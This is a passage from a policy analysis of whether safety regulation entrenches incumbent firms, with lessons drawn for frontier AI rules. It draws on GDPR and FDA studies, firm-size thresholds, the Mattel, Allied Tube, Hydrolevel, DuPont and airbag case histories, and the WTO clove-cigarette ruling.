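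*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) had a better comparison group. A global cloud-computing provider supplied seven years of monthly records on tens of thousands of companies. The paper compared those that operated only within the EU with similar ones in the same industry that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26 percent less data than the American ones and used 15 percent less computation.

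Demirer and colleagues estimated how companies combine data with computation, then calculated how much the price of data would have had to rise to cause these cuts. The average was 22 percent, with 29 percent for the smallest fifth of companies and 14 percent for the largest fifth.

Those are large increases, but they applied to a small part of each company's spending. Data accounts for 23 percent of what these companies spend on data and computation, which is itself a small part of their production costs. Total production costs rose by 0.1 percent in manufacturing and 0.6 percent in software. The study leaves out multinationals, which include the companies that critics expect to gain most. It also leaves out costs that don't vary with the amount of data, such as a compliance officer's salary.

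Together, the GDPR studies support the claim that regulation costs small companies more in proportion to their size, but not the claim that it permanently entrenches market leaders. A cost increase of half a percent can coincide with many exits if the products that left were barely profitable, as the apps were. That is less likely to be true of a company that has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model.

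### When a regulator must approve first

Under the GDPR, a company can launch a product and answer to regulators later, whereas approval rules, such as the MONITOR Act's licence, require permission first. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of drugs before sale, which began in the 1930s. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a drug works.

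In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist L. G. Thomas concluded that FDA regulation had drastically reduced how much small drug companies discovered for the money they spent on research. Large companies suffered much less, and they gained sales as their smaller competitors fell behind. This is close to what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. But the 1962 rules applied to every American drug company at once, so anything else that made discovery harder for small laboratories in those years, such as more expensive science, would look like an effect of the law.

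Clean-air rules for cement plants are in some ways a closer comparison. Cement is expensive to transport, so a few plants dominate each region, and building a new one takes a huge investment. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), the economist Stephen Ryan examined the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act. He modelled how cement producers decide whether to enter a regional market, expand or leave, and used their actual decisions to estimate their costs. If a market stays just as profitable but fewer companies enter, entering has probably become more expensive.

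Ryan found that the amendments substantially raised the cost of entry, and that buyers and producers of cement together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion as a result. Existing plants gained in Ryan's estimates because the rule protected them from newcomers, although counting only the price of the new equipment would have shown a loss for them too. These results depend on the model, and on the assumption that only the amendments made entry more expensive after 1990. They also leave out the value of cleaner air, so they don't show whether the rule was worth having.

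Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. They attribute most of the cost to the tests a company must run before the regulator decides, rather than to the decision itself. The same would be true for AI, and it would hurt an entrant more than an incumbent because the entrant has to pay for its tests before it has sold anything.

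The effect of reputation would probably carry over to AI as well. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a company with more products on the way has a strong reason to behave well, since a good reputation with the regulator may get the next one approved sooner. A start-up submitting its first model has no record with the regulator. Carpenter had already argued in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that approval can favour established companies even when nobody has captured the regulator.

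Other parts of drug regulation fit AI badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, but anyone with an AI model's weights can alter the model, and it is unclear which changes would need new approval. Doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its probability, but catastrophic harm from AI has no established warning signs to measure. A failed drug can be stored safely, but a thief could copy an unreleased model. An AI licence might therefore bring the delays of drug approval without much of the protection. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests could change this, and point out that drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

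They also suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. This is a reason to worry about entrenchment, since even a well-meaning licensing agency would find its job easier if the number of developers stayed small.

### Reading winners and losers from share prices

Company accounts appear late and reflect many influences besides regulation. Event studies try to avoid both problems by looking at how share prices react to news of a regulation. If investors think a rule will raise a company's future profits, they should bid up its shares as soon as they hear of it.

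The researcher first estimates how a company's shares normally move with the whole market, and then calculates the abnormal return, the part of the day's movement that the market does not explain:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the return on the company's shares that day, M is the return on the market, β is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and α is their average return when the market is flat. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market rises by 1 percent on the day a rule appears. The shares should then rise by 1.2 percent. If they fall by 0.8 percent instead, the abnormal return is −2 percent. If the company is worth $1 billion, investors apparently expect the rule to cost it $20 million.

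The method works best when the news comes as a surprise. If a rule will cut a company's value by 5 percent and investors already think it 80 percent likely, the share price will reflect most of the loss before the announcement. The shares will drop by only about 1 percent on the day, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide.

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a strict limit on cotton dust in textile mills, where workers who breathe the dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung. Economists disagreed about how the standard affected textile companies. In *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982), Maloney and McCormick reported that cotton textile companies' share prices had risen on news of it. They argued that a rule can restrict an industry's output enough to raise prices by more than it raises the surviving companies' costs. In *The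 Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (1986), Hughes, Magat and Ricks found that the standard had hurt the companies it covered.

The two teams used different dates and different samples of companies. The standard went through years of proposals, hearings and lawsuits before the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981, so investors did not learn of it all at once. If share prices rose when the final rule appeared, investors may have expected it to raise profits, or they may have feared a stricter one. Tracking prices through the earlier stages helps to separate these explanations because it includes the earlier losses. The later study is therefore more persuasive, although each added date brings in other news that may have moved the shares.

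Neither result provides much evidence about entrants or small mills, because a company that was never founded has no share price and most small mills had none either. Event studies would also be hard to use for AI, because Alphabet's share price depends heavily on Google's advertising business and a state law on safety plans would barely move it.

### Exempting small companies

Legislators can exempt small companies from rules that burden them more than large ones. Demirer suggested this for privacy laws, telling MIT Sloan that "policymakers may want to provide exemptions, if they can, based on firm size." France is a good place to study the effects of such exemptions, because many of its labour-law duties, including a works council and profit-sharing, have traditionally begun when a company reaches 50 employees.

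Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French companies between 1995 and 2007. Many had 49 employees, but sharply fewer had 50. From the size of this gap, they estimated that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of output if wages adjust only partly, and 1.3 percent if wages can fall freely.

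The threshold also seems to affect what companies invent. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and that their innovation increased less than other companies' when demand for their products grew. Small improvements became less common, but ambitious inventions did not. A company that expects a breakthrough to take it far past the threshold has little reason to stay at 49 employees.

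Some of the crowding at 49 employees may exist only on paper. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) found far less of it in payroll records than in companies' self-reported figures. Those companies were apparently under-reporting their workers rather than limiting hiring, so the rules held back less growth and led to more evasion than the crowding alone would suggest.

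The French evidence supports exempting companies far below the threshold, which avoid compliance costs and have no reason to change their plans. It is less encouraging for companies approaching the threshold, which may limit their growth to stay exempt. But an AI developer nearing California's revenue threshold may be doubling its revenue every year, in which case it would lose far more by holding back sales than it would save on compliance.

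### From thousands of firms to a handful

Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that the GDPR affects more than 20 million companies, so a researcher can compare thousands of similar firms and average out the effects of individual misfortunes. The AI frontier has only a handful of developers. If one of them gave up after a safety law passed, nobody could tell from statistics whether the cause was the law, a failed training run or the loss of an investor's confidence. Ryan studied cement, which also has few producers in each region, but he could pool data from many regional markets over many years, whereas frontier AI developers mostly compete in a single world market.

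A legal bill large enough to shut down a hobbyist's app would also be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the huge exit and entry figures from the app stores are a poor guide to the effects of frontier safety standards. Months of delay might matter more to frontier developers, and the drug and cement studies are more relevant to delay than the GDPR studies.

A market this small can also change suddenly. Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. If one of seven equal companies leaves a market, this index rises by about 17 percent, as much as Johnson and colleagues found among website vendors. Thousands of websites made the decisions that caused that increase, and they had reversed it by the end of the year. The exit of a single frontier AI company could cause the same increase, and a replacement would have to raise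 hundreds of millions of dollars before it could reverse it.

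## Case histories: established firms that sought or shaped safety rules

Cases from other industries can provide details that statistics lack, because court records and agency files sometimes show who asked for a clause, who voted for it and which competitor lost business.

### Mattel and the toy law

In 2007, Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than 2 million toys because of lead. Several dozen other companies recalled toys too. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also required companies to have independent laboratories test products made for children aged 12 and under.

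Public alarm, rather than lobbying by Mattel, produced this law. Mattel wanted permission to keep testing its own toys. Claims Journal (2009) reported that the company, which spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008, had pushed hard for a clause on "firewalled" laboratories. The clause lets a manufacturer use a laboratory it owns if the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) finds that this protects consumers at least as well as using an independent one. The laboratory must also shield its results from company pressure and give employees a confidential way to report such pressure.

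The CPSC's staff wanted the commissioners to approve seven laboratories, all of them Mattel's (Ewell, 2009, *Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies*). Four senior officials had checked training records, manuals and organisation charts against the legal requirements, and all agreed. The commissioners approved the laboratories by three votes to none and issued no press release.

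Critics thought it absurd to trust the company whose toys had helped cause the scandal. Mattel replied that its testers worked a few feet from the production lines and could test more than any other toy company. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Mattel also blamed the recalls on outside vendors, and quoted a small-business owner who complained that Mattel's laboratories had failed to catch the problem. Both may be right, since Mattel's checks could have missed a vendor's use of the wrong paint.

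Any manufacturer could apply for the exception, but it first needed its own accredited laboratory, which ruled out people who sewed bibs at home. In 2010 the CPSC approved two more Mattel laboratories, as well as laboratories owned by a Chinese printing company and the notebook maker MeadWestvaco.

The companies that suffered most had largely supported the law's aims. "All of us support the standards in this law, 100 percent," the founder of the Handmade Toy Alliance said in MPR News' *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008). He objected to the testing. A test could cost from a few hundred dollars to many thousands. A $1,000 test would add $10 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 100, but only one cent in a batch of 100,000. A commissioner critical of the rule quoted CPSC staff, who expected a "disproportionate impact on small and low-volume manufacturers". The staff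 put a typical profit at about 5 percent of revenue, so a new cost of 1 percent of revenue would take a fifth of that profit.

The CPSC postponed some of the testing, though many retailers demanded it anyway. In August 2011, Congress voted to ease the testing requirements for small manufacturers, by 421 to 2 in the House and unanimously in the Senate. The relief in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011) is limited to manufacturers with no more than $1 million in annual revenue, adjusted for inflation, and to products of which they made no more than 7,500 units in the previous year. The CPSC must find them a cheaper alternative to independent testing or exempt them from it. They still have to meet the safety limits, but for many rules they can show compliance with their own tests or a supplier's written assurance, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party Testing*.

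The relief does not cover lead paint testing, which mattered most in 2007. A small maker must still pay an outside laboratory for it, according to Compliance Gate's *CPSC Small Batch Manufacturers*. Congress had a good reason to keep this requirement, because lead paint is as poisonous on a handmade toy as on a mass-produced one. But Mattel, the largest company, can do the test in-house because all seven of its laboratories received approval for it.

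In *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*, Adler (2011) defended the testing rule as a change "more of form than of substance" for many manufacturers, which already tested their products carefully. He accepted that smaller businesses had better-founded concerns, and hoped those businesses would survive a "shake-out period". Nobody seems to have counted how many did not survive.

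Toys probably became safer. CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe* (2013) reports that toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013, and recalls for lead from 19 to none. It is harder to tell how much the independent tests contributed. Total recalls had already dropped to 50 in 2009, two years before the CPSC finished its main testing rule, and 2008 was an exceptional year to start from. The lead limits and port inspections must also have helped. A law that limited lead but let small companies do more of their own testing from the start might have achieved much the same benefit at less cost to them.

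### Steel pipes and plastic pipes

Electricians run wires through walls and floors inside tubing called conduit. In 1980, almost all conduit sold in the United States was steel, which the National Electrical Code permitted. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association, writes the code, but many state and local governments adopt it as law with little or no change, and insurers and inspectors rely on it. Indian Head had begun selling plastic conduit, which was more flexible than steel and, the company said, cheaper to install. It asked the association to approve plastic conduit.

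One of the association's expert panels agreed, so the decision went to a majority vote at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and its allies spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that didn't sell electrical products. Group leaders told them where to sit and when to vote, using walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390, and would have passed easily without the recruits.

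The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies, though they had got round its rules, had not broken any. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million for lost profits, an amount that antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was immune from antitrust law because its aim had been to influence the governments that adopt the code. Companies may generally lobby a government for a law that hurts their competitors, a right the Supreme Court had recognised in 1961 in a case about railways campaigning against truckers.

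Seven of the nine justices ruled against Allied. They said it could lobby legislatures and argue its case before the association, but could not fill a private body with voters who shared its financial interest. An AI company asking Congress for a rule is therefore in a stronger legal position than one voting on a competitor's product in an industry standards body.

Allied may have been partly right about safety. There was a scientific basis for fearing that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires, and the jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that it was unsafe. But the jury also found that Allied had less restrictive ways to express its opposition. If the danger was in tall buildings, it did not justify keeping plastic conduit out of low ones. The association narrowed the restriction in its 1984 code, which approved plastic conduit in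 buildings of less than three stories, and its 1987 code approved it in all buildings. The 1980 vote delayed a competing product by at least one edition of the code, and there is no evidence that the wider ban prevented any deaths.

### A letter about boilers

McDonnell & Miller obstructed a competitor by an even simpler method, without changing the relevant safety code. For decades, it had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel supply when the water in a boiler gets so low that the boiler could otherwise overheat or explode. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel entered the market with a cutoff that included a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over a big customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

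The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional association, wrote a boiler code that 46 states had adopted. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) recounts that John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code's section on fuel cutoffs. After McDonnell & Miller executives met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, he and James helped write a letter, worded to get a negative answer, asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code.

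ASME's staff forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. The reply warned that with a time delay there could be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

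The reply was bad engineering. The code required the fuel to stop by the time the water fell to the lowest visible point on the boiler's gauge. If the water drops one centimetre a minute and the device waits one minute, mounting the device at least a centimetre above that point will still stop the fuel in time.

Hydrolevel complained when it learned of the letter, and in June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested part of the reply's wording. Many customers still thought the product broke the rules. After the *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, ASME investigated. It never discovered that James had helped write the original question, so it concluded that its officials had behaved properly. James revealed his role in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but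 before the trial it had to sell all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable even though the society had gained nothing. It reasoned that ASME had lent its reputation to the people who wrote the letter and was best placed to stop such abuse. Safety did not improve. The code stayed the same, and customers avoided a device that could have met it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

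In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply, and for more than a decade it argued that the evidence was too weak to justify strict limits. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont worked on substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped once further regulation looked unlikely.

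British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs and resumed serious work on substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to cut production by half over about a decade. DuPont supported the treaty but not a complete phase-out. In early March 1988, its chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

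Some historians of business see this as a commercial strategy. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that regulation gave DuPont an opportunity to profit. CFCs were an old product that many companies could make, and they made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales. DuPont had the laboratories to develop more expensive substitutes, but customers would not buy them while cheap CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market. An international agreement would also stop European producers from selling CFCs while the United States restricted them.

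DuPont may instead have changed its mind because of the science. In the 1970s it had promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. The timing of the last step fits this explanation well, because the scientific evidence became much stronger in March 1988 while the commercial prospects for substitutes hardly changed. But the new findings also made lawsuits and stricter rules more likely, so an entirely selfish company might have made the same announcement. DuPont's earlier decision to stop work on substitutes is evidence against a long-planned scheme to ban its own product, but it also suggests that the company responded more to regulation than to the original warning.

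Chemical companies without a substitute lost a market, and companies that used CFCs had to redesign their equipment. The rest of the world benefited greatly from the treaty. The 2022 scientific assessment by the United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty bans. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

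DuPont's interests probably did influence the treaty's details. One family of substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, still damages ozone, though much less than CFCs, and the treaty did not restrict it until countries amended the text in 1992. Another, hydrofluorocarbons, does not damage ozone but contains powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed only in 2016 to reduce its use. Critics of DuPont can fairly complain about those gaps, but not about the decision to get rid of CFCs.

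### Carmakers against airbags

Established companies sometimes oppose safety rules, and the airbag is one example. In 1969, US regulators first proposed requiring cars to protect passengers who did nothing to protect themselves, which meant fitting either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The large American carmakers fought the idea for most of the next two decades, though General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s.

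In 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained to President Nixon about safety regulation in a taped White House meeting, and the government then postponed a proposed airbag requirement. A later administration revived the requirement in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. The insurer State Farm challenged the cancellation in court, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had failed to justify it. The Court observed that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Congress made airbags compulsory in all new cars from the 1998 model year, nearly thirty years after they were first proposed.

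The theory of raising rivals' costs easily explains the carmakers' behaviour. Airbags would add to the cost of every car, and none of the big companies had a weaker competitor that the rule was likely to drive out. The insurers also had a financial interest, but theirs was in reducing injuries.

Some of the carmakers' objections were sound. Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill small passengers, and more than 290 people died this way in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Regulators' 1977 prediction that the rule would save about 12,000 lives a year was also far too optimistic, partly because many more people later began to wear seat belts. But the US road safety agency estimates that airbags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, so the rule that established companies had opposed was clearly worth having.

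### The cases that nobody collects

Collections of regulatory capture cases rarely include the airbag, because no company captured the regulator. They are more likely to mention DuPont, or Philip Morris's support for the 2009 US tobacco law. Conclusions drawn from these collections suffer from selection bias, because the cases were chosen for their outcome.

Suppose that leading companies support 20 of 100 safety rules and oppose the rest, and that 5 of the 20 give them an unfair advantage. Three quarters of the rules they support are then fair. A historian who collects only the unfair rules will still find a leading company behind every one, and may overestimate how reliably industry support signals an unfair rule. To measure that reliability, the historian would need to start with a list of all safety rules, including those that never led to a lawsuit.

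Selection can also hide abuses. ASME's own investigators did not discover what James had done, and without his testimony Hydrolevel might have looked like another company with an unpopular product. A smaller company might have given up before reaching court. The true number of abuses could therefore be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

### What the abuses had in common

The steel companies and McDonnell & Miller both gained control over the decision about a competitor's product, which harms competition more than control over the test of one's own. Mattel's laboratories could not fail another company's toys, so the danger was that they would be too lenient with Mattel's. California's SB 53 is more like the Mattel case, because each AI developer sets its own danger thresholds and has no say over anyone else's. Thresholds that are too lenient would put the public at risk but would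 not shut out an entrant. DuPont controlled neither kind of test, since independent scientists measured the ozone.

Exemptions deserve suspicion when only one company, or a few, can use them. Mattel was the first to benefit from the firewall clause, and the requirement to own a laboratory excluded the small makers who most needed cheaper testing. The 2011 relief was also an exemption, but it was based on a maker's size and output, and hundreds of tiny businesses had asked for it. It helps to ask how many companies could meet an exemption's conditions at a reasonable cost, and whether those conditions relate to the danger.

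The most important question is whether safety required keeping the competitor out. Hydrolevel's device could comply with the code if the installer mounted it at the right height, so there was no good reason to reject it. CFCs destroyed ozone no matter who made them, so removing them from the market was justified even if DuPont profited. Allied Tube falls in between, because a real concern about tall buildings became an excuse to exclude plastic from small ones too. In a dispute like that, a regulator needs to compare the ban with the narrowest rule that would deal with the danger.

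## World Trade Organization rulings: how judges separate safety from protectionism

A government that thinks a foreign safety rule is protectionist can complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel, usually of three trade specialists, hears the case, and until December 2019 the losing government could appeal to a standing court called the Appellate Body. These judges have repeatedly had to decide whether a country was protecting the public or shielding domestic producers from competition.

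Most of the relevant rules are in the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement). Its strictest duties apply to technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how companies make it. It calls voluntary rules "standards" and has separate provisions on conformity assessment, the testing and certification that show whether a product meets a rule. Negotiators wrote the agreement for goods, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers AI models. Governments can also invoke national security as a defense.

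### The tests in the TBT Agreement

The dispute over electrical conduit can illustrate the main tests. Suppose a country makes steel conduit, imports plastic conduit, and bans the plastic kind because it may give off toxic fumes in a fire.

Article 2.1 requires that imported products receive "treatment no less favourable" than similar domestic products or similar products from any other country. The ban hurts foreign producers, but the fumes may justify it, unless the country lets its own manufacturers sell steel conduit with a coating that gives off the same fumes.

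Article 2.2 forbids rules that restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". Judges ask how much the rule contributes to its objective and how much it restricts trade. They then compare it with alternatives that the complaining government proposes. An alternative counts only if it restricts trade less, is reasonably available and contributes as much to the objective. If a product's fumes are dangerous only in tall buildings, a ban limited to tall buildings would qualify. Each country may choose how much protection it wants, so a less restrictive rule that left more people exposed would not qualify.

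Under Article 2.4, governments must base their technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's objective. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation serves a recognised objective and follows an international standard, judges presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily unless the complaining government proves otherwise.

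Article 2.8 requires governments to write rules in terms of performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". For conduit, a performance rule would limit the fumes it may give off in a fire, while a design rule would require it to be steel. Performance rules usually suit entrants better because they allow products invented after the rule was written, but they work only if someone can measure the performance that matters.

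### From harm to discrimination

Even a fair safety rule can reduce foreign producers' sales, so judges must complete several steps before finding a breach of Article 2.1.

Judges first check that the measure is a technical regulation and that the imported and domestic products are "like" each other, which mainly means they compete for the same buyers. Then they ask whether the rule has changed the conditions of competition in a way that disadvantages imported products as a group. If it has, they ask whether the harm "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction", meaning a difference in treatment that follows from the rule's public purpose and that the government applies even-handedly. The Appellate Body developed this last test in 2012 from the treaty's preamble and purpose, and the quoted phrase does not appear in the treaty.

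The word "exclusively" makes the test strict, so a rule fails if the danger explains nine tenths of a difference in treatment but nothing legitimate explains the rest.

A disadvantage that comes only from a company's size does not by itself count as discrimination against imports. The Dominican Republic required cigarette companies to post a bond, and Honduras complained that the bond cost its exporter more per cigarette than it cost domestic producers. The Appellate Body rejected the claim in 2005, finding that the cost per cigarette was higher because the importer of Honduran cigarettes sold fewer of them.

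Trade law can deal with AI rules that protect domestic firms from foreign rivals, but it offers little help against rules that entrench incumbents. A foreign entrant that finds audits and safety plans burdensome only because it is small has roughly the same problem as the Honduran exporter.

### The tobacco law of 2009

The Appellate Body set out this test in a case that began with an American law an incumbent had helped to write. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the FDA power over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, had opposed the agency's earlier attempt to regulate them in 1996. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation*, the company objected because the FDA had tried to use its powers over drugs and medical devices, which must be safe and effective. No cigarette could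 meet that requirement, so the agency would have had to ban them all. Philip Morris wanted a separate law under which cigarettes would stay legal.

Philip Morris supported federal regulation partly for commercial reasons. Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) describes a 23-page internal memo from October 1998, when smokers were suing the company for billions of dollars, in which an executive argued for federal regulation. In 2001 a public relations consultant advised the company that other tobacco companies would probably oppose regulation, giving it "a chance to distinguish itself from its competitors".

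After a series of tobacco bills failed, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group, negotiated privately with Philip Morris in 2003 and 2004, mostly through Senator Mike DeWine's office. It didn't tell even its closest allies. Philip Morris dropped its opposition to the marketing limits in the FDA's 1996 rule, and the campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. The deal closely fits Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists, except that here the two sides met.

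Philip Morris's competitors fought the bill, and R.J. Reynolds called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Limits on advertising do make it harder for a smaller brand to win customers from the best-known one. AOL News' *Congress passes historic tobacco bill* also reported their complaint that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) points out that the Act generally required FDA approval for new tobacco products but exempted those on sale by 15 February 2007. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks wanted a tougher law, but thought even a perfect one would benefit Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it. It is difficult to see how Congress could have restricted cigarette advertising without this side effect.

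The Act also banned cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry, chocolate and clove, because they attract young people, but it exempted menthol. Menthol cigarettes made up more than a quarter of the market, and according to *Cigarette Bill Treats Menthol With Leniency*, a 2008 newspaper report republished by CorpWatch, DeWine recalled that the negotiators had compromised on menthol. Senator Judd Gregg would have liked to ban it, but said this "simply wasn't doable". Even the head of a Black anti-smoking network that strongly opposed menthol accepted the exemption for the time being, because insisting on a ban might have stopped the bill from passing.

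The menthol exemption complicates the claim that Philip Morris was disadvantaging its American rivals. It protected Reynolds and Lorillard, which were fighting the bill and sold the leading menthol brands, Newport, Kool and Salem. Philip Morris also benefited, because its Marlboro Menthol was growing quickly. The flavours that Congress banned had few American producers to defend them.

### What the judges decided about cloves

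Nearly all the clove cigarettes sold in the United States came from Indonesia. Indonesia complained to the WTO, and in September 2011 a panel ruled mostly in its favour on equal treatment. The United States appealed, which led to the ruling in *United States – Measures Affecting the Production and Sale of Clove Cigarettes* (2012).

Everyone agreed that the flavour ban was a technical regulation, but the United States argued that clove and menthol cigarettes were not "like products". It said that people smoked menthols mainly to satisfy a nicotine addiction and cloves mainly for pleasure. The Appellate Body replied that both kinds of cigarette could serve both purposes, and that enough smokers would substitute one for the other to make them like products.

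The panel had reached the same conclusion for different reasons. It had compared the products in light of the law's purpose, reducing youth smoking, and so looked mainly at young smokers. The Appellate Body thought that likeness should depend on competition between the products, and that the law's purpose mostly belonged later in the analysis. This approach is safer because, if purpose decided which products to compare, a government could avoid the comparison by describing its purpose in a way that put its own producers' goods in a separate category.

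The ban clearly harmed imports, since American shops could sell menthol cigarettes but not clove ones. The United States could still argue that the law never mentioned nationality, that Indonesia could sell ordinary or menthol cigarettes in America, and that American companies could no longer sell flavoured cigarettes either. But American-made cigarettes made up between 94.3 and 97.4 percent of those sold in the country from 2000 to 2009, and the other banned flavours had been on sale only briefly and had sold little. In practice, the banned products were mainly Indonesian, and the permitted products that competed with them were mainly American.

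The remaining question was whether the difference had a legitimate reason. The law aimed to stop young people from starting to smoke, and flavours help them start by hiding the harshness of tobacco. Menthol does this as well as clove does. Delnevo, Giovenco and Villanti (2020), in *Assessment of Menthol and Nonmenthol Cigarette Consumption in the US*, cite a figure of 52.5 percent for menthol use among young American smokers, and report that the FDA's scientific advisers linked menthol to more people taking up smoking. By the law's own reasoning, menthol should have been among the first flavours banned.

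The United States gave two reasons for exempting menthol cigarettes. Millions of adults smoked them, so a sudden ban might have overwhelmed doctors with people in withdrawal, and it might also have created a black market. The Appellate Body answered that smokers are addicted to nicotine, not menthol, and that ordinary cigarettes would remain on sale.

This addresses the worry about withdrawal better than the worry about smuggling. A person who dislikes ordinary cigarettes might well buy smuggled menthols, and the judges cited no evidence on how many would. But later experience supports their scepticism about smuggling. Canada and the European Union have since banned menthol cigarettes, and researchers have not found that illicit sales followed, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026).

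The panel had gone further and treated the American reasons as illegitimate because they were about avoiding costs. The Appellate Body disagreed. A government may try to limit the costs of regulation, as long as it doesn't discriminate against imports to do so. This allows exemptions that spare a country's hospitals or small businesses, but the government has to show that the exemption would make sense even if the exempted producers were foreign.

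Some trade lawyers disliked letting judges decide which regulatory distinctions are legitimate. Howse (2012) defended the approach in *More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case*, tracing it to the balance that the TBT Agreement and older trade law strike between a country's right to regulate and the wish to avoid restricting trade.

### Why the health purpose survived

Indonesia had also argued that the ban restricted trade more than necessary. The panel rejected this claim, and Indonesia did not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act’s Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* explains why the claim failed. The panel accepted that reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim. Indonesia then had to show either that banning clove cigarettes would make no material contribution to that aim, or that some less restrictive measure would reduce youth smoking by a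 comparable amount. It showed neither, and it also failed to show that a performance rule would have been appropriate under Article 2.8.

A ban can be necessary for health and still be discriminatory. The judges tested necessity by comparing the clove ban with other ways of reducing youth smoking, and equal treatment by comparing cloves with menthols. Suppose that banning cloves would keep 1,000 teenagers from smoking and banning menthols would keep 50,000 from smoking. The clove ban would still be worth having, and the larger benefit from banning menthols would be a reason to extend the ban to them.

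The Appellate Body said of its decision, "we are not saying that the United States cannot ban clove cigarettes". The United States could comply by banning menthols as well or by allowing cloves again. The exemption for menthols, which made the law discriminatory, also did the most to weaken it as a health measure. The Examination cites research suggesting that a menthol ban could prevent 650,000 early deaths over four decades.

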